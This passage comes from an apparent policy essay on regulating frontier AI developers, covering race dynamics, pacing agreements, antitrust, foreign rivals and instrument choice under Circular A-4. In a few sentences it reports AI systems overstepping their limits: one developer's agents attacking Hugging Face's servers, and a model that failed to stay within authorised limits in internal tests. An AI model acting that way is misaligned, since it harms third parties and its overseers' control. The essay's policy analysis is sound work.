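Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely: trust that others will cooperate, a large shared gain from cooperating, a small loss for a developer that cooperates alone, a small advantage for one that cheats, and a large shared loss if everyone cheats. The fine reduces the advantage from cheating. A developer can also reduce its loss from cooperating alone. If it could find out within three months that its rival had skipped the safeguard, and then drop its own, it would lose about $30 million instead of $120 million,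 and would need to be only 50 per cent sure that its rival would cooperate. Competing again with each new model also makes cooperation more likely, because a developer that cheats on one model can expect its rival to retaliate on the next.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different model. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, firms prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop. But if they cannot monitor one another well, they enter a war of attrition, in which each continues while waiting for the others to stop.

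Neither game applies if the developers have too little to lose. If a catastrophe would cost each of them only $50 billion, each would be $75 million a year worse off when both installed, so they would not want an agreement even if someone could enforce it. The agency would then be dealing with the simple externality again.

### Which game the developers are playing

Writers disagree about whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, as the titles of RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* and the forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* show. The events of 2026 are more useful evidence, though they do not settle the question.

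In February, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This change would be expected in a race, since Anthropic's caution now depends on how close its competitors are. It does not show which of the two games developers are playing, because a careful company might abandon a one-sided promise in either.

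OpenAI then paused without waiting for its rivals. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and work on its next model after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI had released a successor by late November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. These pauses show that carelessness is not always in a developer's interest. But a company whose agents have just broken into someone else's servers has its own legal and commercial reasons to stop, so the pauses provide little evidence about whether it would accept a long delay to protect strangers.

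Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in an essay on 12 September. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours. Frontier-lab employees have also published an open letter, which *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz 2026) links to the question of what pacing would mean. Statements like these are not evidence of which of the two games developers are playing. In both tables, each developer gains $50 million if everyone installs the safeguard, so even a developer that would cheat without a binding rule has a reason to call for one. Signing a letter also requires little sacrifice. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, did more by resigning, partly because of his colleagues' fears about AI, but one resignation is weak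 evidence of what companies will do.

Delays that cost money are better evidence. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation and steps that Anthropic had taken on its own. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. No incident prompted the delay, and smaller research projects continue. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026). Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic accepted some delay without a matching pause from Google, which a pure prisoner's dilemma would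 not predict.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one, and that Anthropic's products kept shipping. In October, before its shares began trading, the company had told investors about the delay in a legal filing and warned that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors. The filing makes the delay more credible and is evidence that caution puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage. But the objection about checking is serious, because in an assurance game a pause that rivals cannot verify gives them no reason to pause too. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) also reports a claim that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as quickly as last year, which is possible even with a six-week delay.

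Meta is the main dissenter. ETV Bharat reported in September that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, though he also said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. One holdout matters a great deal if attackers can choose the least protected model. If a developer has five rivals and each is 95 per cent likely to take care, the chance that all five do is about 77 per cent, below the 80 per cent the developer needs in the assurance game.

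The evidence for an assurance game is strongest for delays of a few weeks, which several developers have accepted. Anthropic's February policy change suggests that a delay long enough to lose a lead is closer to a prisoner's dilemma. An agency could look for the effect of racing by comparing developers' release plans and safety budgets before and after a rival's launch.

### Common standards and limits on pace

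A standard that applies to every developer removes the advantage of skipping a safeguard while leaving companies free to compete on everything else. Anderljung and colleagues consider self-regulation a useful first step but unlikely to be enough, and want governments to be able to penalise developers that break safety standards. Self-regulation may fall short because, as the tables show, a voluntary standard can hold in the assurance game but not in the prisoner's dilemma.

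Private regulators could check compliance in a regulatory market, where the government sets safety targets and licenses the regulators, and each developer must hire one. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models such a market in a race between developers. If skipping precautions makes a developer one and a half times as fast, the paper's formulas imply that developers would be better off all taking care when the risk of disaster is above 33 per cent, but tend to do so only when it is above 78 per cent. Between those levels, regulation can make them all better off. These levels are high because the calculation counts only the developers' own losses. Adding the public's losses would justify regulation at much lower risks.

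Bova and colleagues recommend that the government pay the private regulators except when they miss unsafe behaviour that they should have caught. If it paid them only for catching careless developers, a regulator that deterred carelessness would earn nothing and have no reason to keep investing in better tests. To apply this rule, the government must find some of the misses itself, so it cannot leave all the expertise to private companies.

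A synchronised limit on pace goes further than a safety standard because it also slows careful developers. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help build later ones, with an exception for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. If every developer must wait, none loses its place in the race, so the requirement is much easier to accept than a delay by one company.

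A 60-day wait would still cost the public something. Suppose each new generation of models is worth an extra $6 billion a year to users, and the wait delays the next generation by the full 60 days. Users would lose about $1 billion, so the wait is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by at least 1 in 1,000, which is the whole annual risk in the safeguard example. Amodei's case for the wait therefore depends on his view that AI may soon be able to build its own successors, which he considers much more dangerous than today's models. An agency would need evidence for that view, especially because a limit on pace resembles the production quotas that the Circular presumes against.

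Any limit also needs a measure that outsiders can check. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity has changed over time and proposed using it to measure pace. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts the next piece of text, and a lower figure generally means a better model. It is easy to calculate, but later training might improve a model's dangerous skills in ways it does not capture. OpenAI's leaders responded to Amodei's second essay by suggesting flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system could become, which would be even harder to measure.

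### Antitrust clearance

Developers could agree on precautions without a new rule, but antitrust law may prevent this because an agreement to slow development can look like an agreement to restrict output. Holland & Knight, a law firm, considers such agreements a significant risk under the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, and says existing exemptions offer only partial protection. The competition agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that the agencies had not replaced the guidelines by July 2026.

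Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law in September. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, replied that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected that a few large companies should not write the rules under a waiver. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been discussing safety for weeks and did not need a waiver to do so.

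Part of this dispute is about different kinds of agreement, since sharing a method of attack so that others can defend against it is very different from agreeing when to release a product. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that a 2014 policy statement by the competition agencies supports sharing technical information about cyber threats, but does not necessarily cover agreements on pace or release dates. As described, a proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would protect the sharing of information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data, but not a joint slowdown. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* relays a report that the proposal has become part of the annual defence bill.

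Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable about a slowdown, because developers could profit from one even if it did nothing for safety. Each would save the cost of keeping up with the others, while customers would wait longer for better models. An antitrust clearance should therefore name the precaution it covers, let smaller companies take part, and expire unless officials find that the precaution still reduces risk. Companies can already ask the Justice Department for its view of a planned collaboration, which may be enough for joint tests or common security standards.

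Antitrust clearance allows developers to cooperate but doesn't require them to. That can solve an assurance game, especially if they also agree to inspections. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would sign the agreement and then break it, so the government would have to enforce the precaution. A statute that imposed the same limit on everyone would also make an agreement between rivals unnecessary.

### Rivals outside American jurisdiction

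US developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Amodei's second essay. A US rule can cover foreign companies that sell in America, but it can do little about a model that a Chinese company trains and uses in China. Askell and colleagues write that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so strict national rules may lead countries to compete for these companies by offering weaker rules.

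An agency would have to estimate how much activity a rule would push abroad. Suppose the risk from a model is proportional to its use, and the safeguard drives some users to an unprotected foreign model with the same 1-in-1,000 annual chance of catastrophe. If a fifth of the use moves, the safeguard prevents $400 million of expected harm a year instead of $500 million, still well above its $100 million cost. About 80 per cent of the use would have to move before the net benefit disappeared. If the foreign model were four times as dangerous, that threshold would fall to about 11 per cent. The objection that China will not adopt the same safeguard is therefore weak if the safeguard is cheap and few customers notice it, but strong if it sends many of them to a more dangerous product.

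American developers' lead gives them some room for delay. A single six-week delay uses up about an eighth to a quarter of a lead of six to 12 months. If a required wait added two or three months to every generation, and Chinese developers did not slow down, a six-month lead would be gone after two or three generations. Some precautions, however, protect the lead. Anthropic is using part of its delay to make its model's weights harder to steal, and a theft could give a rival in a day what would otherwise take it months.

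Governments also have more to lose from coming second than companies do, because the winner may gain military power. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the state that is behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up, but greater hostility can increase the danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) considers when self-interest could lead countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In its model, a government either pauses completely or races with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and its choice depends partly on how much the winner would gain over the loser. A high risk of catastrophe is a good reason to stop if winning means only somewhat higher income, but a government may accept such a risk to avoid living under a rival's power.

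An international agreement would need verification even more than a domestic one, since no court could make either government pay. Inspectors might check large computing centres or watch agreed safety tests without learning how each side trains its models. Axios reported in September that the United States and China had agreed on a "super intelligence" dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, with another exchange due by November. Reporting an accident to the other side can prevent a dangerous misunderstanding and reveals less about capabilities than a full exchange of test results. Such reporting does not limit what either country builds, so for now an American agency should assume in its baseline that Chinese developers will continue at their own pace.

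## Market power, misjudged risk and failures of government

Frontier AI developers might take more care if fewer of them were racing each other. In one case of the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, cutting the number of teams from five to two eliminates the danger. An agency might therefore welcome concentration as a safety measure, but Circular A-4 treats market power as a market failure. The Circular also recognises misjudged risk, and public needs unrelated to markets, as reasons to regulate. Whichever justification an agency chose, it would have to answer critics who think its rule could do more harm than the market failure it was meant to correct.

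### Market power

Aitken (2007), testifying for OIRA, gave natural monopolies as the classic case for regulating market power. Frontier AI does not look like a natural monopoly, because several companies sell models of similar ability. An agency would also struggle to show that any of them is holding back output to raise prices. Even if it could, high prices do not endanger third parties, and the usual remedy, antitrust enforcement, would lower prices without making models safer.

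Market concentration also corrects developers' incentives less than the race model suggests. If two developers with $50 billion each merged, the safeguard would save the new company $50 million a year in expected damages, half its cost. Four such developers would have to merge for the safeguard to pay for itself.

With fewer developers, outsiders would lose a source of scrutiny, because rivals have the skill to find faults in one another's models and a commercial reason to publicise them. Suppose the staff of each developer have an independent 20 per cent chance of noticing a dangerous fault that all their models share. The chance that somebody notices is 67 per cent with five developers and 36 per cent with two. A regulator would also have fewer companies to compare and might come to depend on a company it supervises for expertise.

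OMB's warning against rules that increase market power for selected firms matters more in practice. A safeguard that costs every developer $100 million a year takes 1 per cent of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion, but 20 per cent at one that earns $500 million. If the smaller company closes, the others can charge more.

OIRA treats payments that only move money from one group to another as transfers, not costs, so most of a price rise would not count against the rule. Suppose customers spend $20 billion a year on models, and the loss of smaller rivals raises prices by 5 per cent and cuts sales by 5 per cent. Customers pay $950 million more for what they still buy, which is a transfer. The cost to society of the lost sales depends on how far prices were already above the cost of running the models, and developers have to charge more than that to recover what they spent on training.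 The loss would be about $25 million if prices had equalled the running cost, but about $525 million if they had been twice as high, which is more than the safeguard's net benefit of $400 million. An agency should therefore estimate how many developers would leave before it sets a uniform requirement, and ask whether the small ones' models are dangerous enough to need it.

Even if the agency found market power, controls on prices or entry would be a poor remedy. Dudley (2025), in *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*, cites a large body of evidence that such controls have disrupted competition and benefited organised interests at the expense of weaker, more scattered ones.

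### Misjudged risk

An AI catastrophe is the kind of rare, severe event that OMB thinks people often misjudge, but an agency would have to document that they misjudge this one.

Psychologists have plenty of evidence that people tend to misjudge small risks of catastrophe. *High Stakes Decision Making*, a review of the research, found that people still tend to rely on rules of thumb when the potential losses are catastrophic. People often make too little use of probabilities and fail to distinguish between them. A board that regards risks of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 as equally negligible will see no value in a safeguard that reduces the first to the second, however much the company stands to lose. Kunreuther and Meyer (2020) argue that decision-makers in business and government prepare too little for rare disasters.

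This does not show that AI developers underestimate their own risk. Sunstein (2002) notes that people who lack statistics fall back on rules of thumb, which can mislead in either direction. A busy executive may underestimate the danger, but someone who has just read about a rogue AI may just as easily overestimate it.

Dudley wants regulators to show that people behave irrationally, and do not learn, in the specific situation the rule covers. Kenkel doubts that economists can yet measure welfare reliably when people's choices are mistaken, and fears that analysts would substitute their own values. Graham and Noe (2026), in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review*, are more favourable to behavioural economics. Both worked at OIRA when it issued the 2003 Circular, and they concede that its coverage of the field was quite limited. They think the withdrawn 2023 text improved on it by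 explaining how behavioural findings bear on market failure, although scholars still dispute the details. They also want OIRA to start an initiative on market-failure analysis, and give AI as their example of a technology that a careless rule could harm.

An agency looking for documented errors about AI might turn to the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of when an AI model would complete, with 80 per cent success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median answer was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Each group's median forecast for the end of 2026 was that models would manage tasks of three to four hours, up from 1.5 hours when the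 survey began in April.

The medians for eight-hour tasks are so far apart that at least one group is probably misjudging the speed of progress. But misjudging when models will master a task does not necessarily mean misjudging the chance of a catastrophe. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* did ask about catastrophe, including the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population, but nobody can check the answers in time. If the true annual chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the world has a 99 per cent chance of getting through a decade without one. If it is 1 in 100,000, the chance is 99.99 per cent. A regulator could therefore learn almost nothing from ten years without a catastrophe about which figure was right.

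A good record on other questions does not show whose estimates of AI risk are right either. In 2022 the institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast risks to humanity. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared their answers on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Participants' estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from about 1 in a million at the 5th percentile to 37 per cent at the 95th, according to a reader's comment on the forum post *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. The range is so wide that many of the estimates must be badly wrong, but an agency cannot tell which ones.

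The wording of the questions also matters. The institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the survey panel, because it had reported answers as probabilities when the question asked how the panel itself would later judge events.

Developers' own forecasts would be better evidence. An agency could regularly ask executives for the chance that a model will break out of its test environment in the next three months, then compare many of their forecasts with what happened. If events they had given a 1 in 100 chance happened 1 time in 10, that would be the kind of documented mistake in a specific situation that Dudley asks for. The delays that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted in 2026 suggest that companies do learn from incidents, but they can't learn to judge catastrophic risk by going through repeated catastrophes.

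If the agency found such a mistake, it would have a reason to prefer some instruments over others. Suppose a developer would lose $300 billion in a catastrophe and puts the annual chance of one at 1 in 10,000, when it is really 1 in 1,000. It would expect the safeguard to save it $15 million a year, when the true figure is $150 million. Liability would not solve this, because even a developer that had to pay the full $1 trillion would expect to save only $50 million a year. A charge based on the regulator's estimate would fall by $500 million a year if the developer adopted the safeguard, and neither that reduction nor a safety standard would depend on the developer's beliefs. Both instruments rely on the regulator's estimate being better than the developer's.

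A gentler remedy is to correct the developer's judgement of the risk. Kunreuther and Meyer propose a behavioural risk audit, which helps an organisation anticipate its likely errors before it makes them. An agency could require a developer's board to go through one and to hear an independent estimate of the risk. A corrected estimate would be enough to make the developer with $300 billion buy the safeguard. A developer with only $50 billion would still refuse, because it would not pay for most of the harm.

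### Comparing the market with a real regulator

All these calculations assume a rule that works as designed. Dudley, a former head of OIRA, objects to comparing an imperfect market with a flawless government. Regulators face pressure from special interests, and their biases may be the same as those they want to correct, or worse. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI, 2003), which campaigns for deregulation, went further, complaining that the idea of market failure had sent analysts searching for "imperfections" by measuring reality against a utopian perfect market. In *OMB’s Problematic Circular A-4 Rewrite*, CEI claims that agencies' expertise is more fallible than outside expertise. For frontier AI, much of that outside expertise belongs to the developers, whose incentives are the problem.

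The general point is sound, and an agency can quantify it. Suppose a rule brings the usual net gain of $400 million if it succeeds, but if it fails, it prevents no harm, still costs $100 million a year, and blocks another $200 million of useful work. The rule is then worth issuing only if its chance of success is at least 43 per cent.

Capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, could lower that chance. The safeguard is worth about $1.40 a year to each American, which is too little to make anyone follow a rulemaking. A developer, however, could save $100 million a year by having the requirement weakened. A regulator that oversees only a few companies would also probably hire their former staff and use their tests. Large developers might support a strict rule if it hurt smaller rivals more. Capture can therefore produce a rule that is too weak for the danger or too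 heavy for newcomers, and an agency should check for both.

Government can also fail by acting too slowly. Suppose the safeguard will work for three years before attackers learn to defeat it, and a rule issued today would bring a net gain of $1.2 billion over that time. If the agency needed two years to write the rule, the gain would fall to $400 million. If the rule then stayed on the books for four years after the safeguard stopped working, the wasted expense would cancel that gain too. OMB has made repeals faster and told agencies to skip public comment when they repeal "facially unlawful" rules, according to National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives* (2025). But an obsolete safety rule is not unlawful, so an expiry date in the original rule would be a more reliable way to end it.

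A standard can also be wrong from the start. If every developer had to use the same approved filter, an attack that got past it at one developer would work at all of them. Graham and Noe recall Breyer's warning about "tunnel vision", in which conscientious officials pursue a single goal until they do more harm than good. Graham and Noe think OIRA can counteract this because it sees the benefits and costs of many agencies' rules.

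Sometimes the government has caused the problem it wants to solve. An agency that cited undisclosed test results as a reason to regulate would have to explain why the administration stopped CAISI, the government's own testing centre, from publishing its assessments in June 2026. Reversing that decision would be cheaper than issuing a new rule.

### The cost of waiting

Doing nothing also has an expected cost, which in the safeguard example is $400 million to society for each year without the rule. This loss won't appear in any company's accounts, and governments can easily overlook it. Shapiro points out that the first Trump administration's budgets for regulatory costs left out benefits, and the current deregulation order does too.

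In the 2003 Circular, OMB asks agencies to consider more research before they regulate when uncertainty could change the conclusion, especially if a rule would force large or irreversible investments. An agency that goes ahead must explain why the costs of further research, including "any harm from delay in public protection", exceed its value.

Suppose the annual chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, and a year of research would reveal which. At the lower chance, the safeguard prevents only $5 million of expected harm a year, for a net loss of $95 million. Requiring it now brings an average net gain of $152.5 million a year across the two cases. If the agency waits a year and then requires it only if the chance is 1 in 1,000, the average net gain is $200 million a year after the wait. Waiting therefore forgoes $152.5 million in the first year and adds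 $47.5 million in each later year, so it takes more than three years to pay off.

The agency could do better still by requiring the safeguard now and repealing the rule if the research showed a low risk. It would then gain $152.5 million in the first year and $200 million a year afterwards. This works only if developers can drop the safeguard cheaply and the agency really would repeal the rule. Dudley makes a related argument that agencies should design rules they can learn from and review later. But no one knows how to learn the probability of an AI catastrophe in a year, and an agency that waits for that knowledge may wait indefinitely. It would be better to use a delay to test whether the safeguard works.

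### A compelling need without a market failure

An agency that could not prove a market failure might claim another compelling public need, most plausibly national security. The Cato Institute criticised this option in 2003 for accepting a weaker rationale than the earlier guidelines, which had required an agency to explain which market failure it proposed to remedy.

The agency must still identify the problem and assess its significance, and the Mercatus Center advises agencies to give evidence of the problem instead of just citing a statute. The agency should ordinarily compare at least three options, including one stricter and one more lenient than the rule it prefers. OMB also requires a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty if the rule's annual effects exceed $1 billion. They would exceed it if the safeguard brought its $500 million of benefits at each of three developers.

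Expert opinion can help to show that a need is significant. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the national security experts it surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. The respondents included former under secretaries and retired senior officers. The survey is evidence that informed people take the danger seriously, but not of how large the danger is or whether a given rule would reduce it. The full report, *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), covers only 111 people and had support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

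Courts may require more. Graham and Noe cite the Supreme Court's statement in *Michigan v. EPA* that no regulation is "appropriate" if it does significantly more harm than good. They also describe a 2026 decision in which a Texas federal court struck down a Federal Trade Commission rule on merger notifications, partly because the Commission had not adequately justified the costs or considered less burdensome alternatives. Some agencies have also limited their own grounds for regulating. The Department of Transportation's new procedures, for example, aim to tie its regulations to identified market failures or statutory mandates, according to National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement* (2026).

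An agency that relies on national security alone also loses its best guide to choosing a remedy. Suppose officials learn that a terrorist group plans to use a commercial model to design a pathogen, and the developer has not installed the safeguard. If the developer does not know about the group, a confidential briefing may be enough. If it knows but expects strangers to bear the harm, the government needs to impose a requirement or a charge. If it fears losing customers to a rival, the requirement has to cover the rival as well. If no working safeguard exists yet, the government should pay for research. The threat to national security is the same in every case. Dudley and 18 other specialists in regulatory analysis concluded in 2017 that rules that do not identify an underlying failure are likely to produce lower net benefits than rules that correctly identify one.

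The agency may not need the security argument. An attack on the public with a commercial model harms people who never dealt with the developer, so evidence of a security threat can also support a claim of an externality. The agency would then need to show how much of the loss the developer expects to bear, which it must know anyway to choose between liability and a standard. The security argument is most useful by itself where the government wants something that no private market would provide, such as secret intelligence about who is trying to misuse a model.

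## Choosing instruments when several failures occur together

A developer may turn down the $100 million safeguard for four reasons at once. Strangers would bear most of the loss, officials may not know how dangerous the model is, nobody may have paid for the research that would improve the safeguard, and a rival may be close behind. Under Tinbergen's rule, the number of instruments depends on the number of targets, so an agency that finds all four failures does not need four rules. It must still know how each instrument affects every failure, including those it was not designed for.

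### Eight instruments and four diagnoses

In the table, an instrument "acts on the cause" if it can at least partly correct the distorted decision by itself. It "supports" if it only makes another instrument work better.

| Instrument | Unpaid harm | Unequal information | Underfunded research | Races |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | Supports | Acts on the cause | Can worsen | Can worsen |
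| Audits | Supports | Acts on the cause | No effect | Supports |
| Liability with insurance | Acts on the cause | Supports | No effect | Acts on the cause |
| Charges | Acts on the cause | Can worsen | Supports | Acts on the cause |
| Safety standards | Acts on the cause | Acts on the cause | Can worsen | Acts on the cause |
| Licensing | Acts on the cause | Acts on the cause | Can worsen | Acts on the cause |
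| Research funding | Supports | Supports | Acts on the cause | Supports |
| Coordinated limits on pace | No effect | Supports | No effect | Acts on the cause |

Standards and licences have the same marks throughout the table, so it gives no reason to prefer a licence. An agency would need another reason, such as the danger of publishing model weights, which nobody can withdraw once they are released.

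Some of these marks are debatable. A safety standard gives customers no information, but it can repair a market that hidden quality has damaged. With one reliable and one unreliable medical model from the earlier example, only the unreliable model sells if hospitals cannot tell them apart, and society gains $1 million a year. If a standard bans unreliable models, the reliable one sells instead, and the gain is $2 million. Disclosure allows both to sell at suitable prices, for a gain of $3 million. The regulator needs the same test results either way, so OMB is right to prefer disclosure when the buyer is the person at risk.

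A charge can worsen the problem of hidden information because it rewards a developer for hiding a bad result. A developer that admits its model is dangerous pays $100 million a year for the safeguard and $500 million a year for the remaining risk. If it can pass the model off as harmless, it saves the full $600 million. Under a standard that applies only to dangerous models, it would save only the $100 million. An agency would therefore need better audits to use a charge than to use a standard.

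Liability can also discourage developers from recording what they know. Insurance offsets this only if the insurer can inspect the developer and refuse to pay when it finds concealment.

Research funding can make harm cheaper to prevent, but it does not make anyone pay for the harm that occurs. If researchers cut the safeguard's cost from $100 million to $20 million a year, even a developer with only $50 billion to lose would install it, because it would save $25 million in expected damages. The externality would still exist, but it would no longer affect this decision. The table marks research funding as "supports" because an agency cannot count on such a result.

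The marks for underfunded research depend on how the rule is written. Disclosure does harm mainly if developers must also share new safety methods, and a standard does harm mainly if it leads developers to duplicate one another's research.

### How instruments help and hinder one another

Audits can make liability effective. Suppose a developer has $200 billion in assets and a negligence rule applies, so it owes damages for a catastrophe only if it failed to install the safeguard. Without the safeguard, it would owe an average of $200 million a year if victims could always prove their case. If they can prove it only 40 per cent of the time, the safeguard saves the developer $80 million a year, which is less than its $100 million cost, so the developer doesn't buy it. If audit records raise the victims' chance of proving their case to 80 per cent, the safeguard saves $160 million a year, and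 the developer buys it.

A safety standard can weaken liability if courts treat compliance as proof of sufficient care. Suppose a second precaution costs $10 million a year and removes a fifth of the risk that remains after the safeguard, saving society $100 million a year. A developer with $300 billion to lose would save $30 million a year in expected damages, so it would take the precaution, but only if it could still owe damages after meeting the standard. If compliance is a complete defence, the precaution saves the developer nothing, and society forgoes a net gain of $90 million a year. The defence makes no difference for a developer with $50 billion, because the precaution would save it only $5 million a year, less than its cost. A legislature that wants to reward compliance should therefore be most careful with the richest developers, because liability can still give them a reason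 to take further precautions.

Disclosing test results can help a regulator but also lead a rival to drop its safeguard. In the earlier example with ten models, test results were worth up to $400 million a year to a regulator that could then require the safeguard only for the dangerous model. But if publishing the results convinced a careful rival that it was falling behind, and the rival dropped its safeguard, society would lose the same $400 million. Confidential reports avoid most of this risk, especially if the regulator publishes only whether each developer complies.

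Regulators often need research before they can set a standard. Until someone develops a test that distinguishes working safeguards from useless ones, they can require only general care. Once the test exists, inspectors can use it, insurers can offer discounts for passing it, and courts can ask why a developer didn't run it.

An agency that proposes several instruments together should count a safeguard's benefits only once. If a standard already requires the safeguard, a charge on the remaining risk adds no further benefit from that safeguard. The charge is worth adding only for other precautions that developers might discover.

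### When nobody is sure the safeguard works

A standard that requires the safeguard brings a net gain of $400 million a year, before enforcement costs, if the safeguard works. Suppose it works only with probability r, and otherwise costs $100 million and achieves nothing. The expected net benefit, in millions of dollars a year, is:

500r − 100

This breaks even at r = 0.2. With enforcement costs of $20 million a year, it breaks even at 0.24.

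Doubt about r also makes a trial of the safeguard worth paying for. If r is above 0.2, the agency would require the safeguard even without a trial, so a trial saves $100 million a year if the safeguard fails, which is worth $100(1 − r) million a year on average. If r is below 0.2, the agency would not require the safeguard without a trial, so a successful trial makes a gain of $400 million possible, which is worth $400r million on average.

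Suppose the trial costs $30 million and gives a definite answer after a year. Suppose also that attackers will defeat the safeguard after three years, which leaves the agency two years to use the answer, and that developers can drop the safeguard cheaply if it fails.

| Chance that it works | Standard now, per year | Value of the trial over two years | Best course |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | −$90 million | $16 million | Neither |
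| 10% | −$50 million | $80 million | Trial first, then a standard if it passes |
| 30% | $50 million | $140 million | Standard now, with a trial alongside |
| 50% | $150 million | $100 million | Standard now, with a trial alongside |
| 90% | $350 million | $20 million | Standard alone |

The trial is worth its cost when r is between about 0.04 and 0.85. The agency should therefore start with research if it is sceptical, combine research with the standard if it is unsure, and omit research if it is confident. If developers have already run the trial, the agency should start with disclosure of the results instead. The reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have cost about $1 million a year, so asking for existing results is worthwhile at almost any r.

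This doubt weakens liability more than it weakens a standard. A developer with $300 billion to lose expects the safeguard to save it $150r million, so it buys the safeguard only if r is above two-thirds, although society would want it to buy at any r above 0.2. Liability works better if the developer privately knows whether the safeguard works, because a developer with enough to lose will then install it only if it does.

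A charge does not necessarily use that private knowledge. If the regulator reduces the charge by $300 million because it believes r is 0.6, a developer will install the safeguard to get the reduction, even if its own tests show the safeguard is useless. To prevent this, the regulator would have to base the reduction on evidence that the safeguard works, which would again require trials and audits.

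A limit on pace does not depend on r, so an agency might consider one when no safeguard works, but the delay can cost more than the harm it avoids. Delaying a model with a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of catastrophe by 60 days avoids about $164 million of expected harm, assuming the older model carries none of that risk. The same delay cost users about $1 billion in the earlier example. It would break even at an annual chance of about 1 in 160. An agency that proposed a limit on pace because safeguards were unreliable would need evidence of a risk at least that large, or a convincing account of what developers would accomplish during the delay.

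### Finding the lead diagnosis

When several failures occur together, an agency can ask what each developer would do if one failure were removed. Suppose one developer has $50 billion to lose and another has $300 billion. If installing the safeguard would also cause the richer developer to lose $80 million of profit a year to a rival, it would refuse, because its private cost would be $180 million and its savings only $150 million. Without the lost profit, its cost would fall to $100 million and it would install the safeguard.

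Ending the race would change only the richer developer's decision. Making both developers pay for all the harm they could cause would change both decisions, because the safeguard would then save each $500 million a year. Telling customers about the danger would change neither decision, since customers would pay at most $5 million more. For these two developers, the analysis should treat unpaid harm as the main market failure and the race as a reason to apply the rule to everyone on the same date.

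This method needs an estimate of each developer's possible losses and of the profit it would lose to rivals. An agency could get rough figures from company accounts, release plans and confidential interviews. If small changes in the estimates change the diagnosis, the agency should choose an instrument that works under either one.

### A model statement of need

A short statement of need for the safeguard could read as follows. The figures come from the example, and a real agency would also have to cite the statute authorising its rule.

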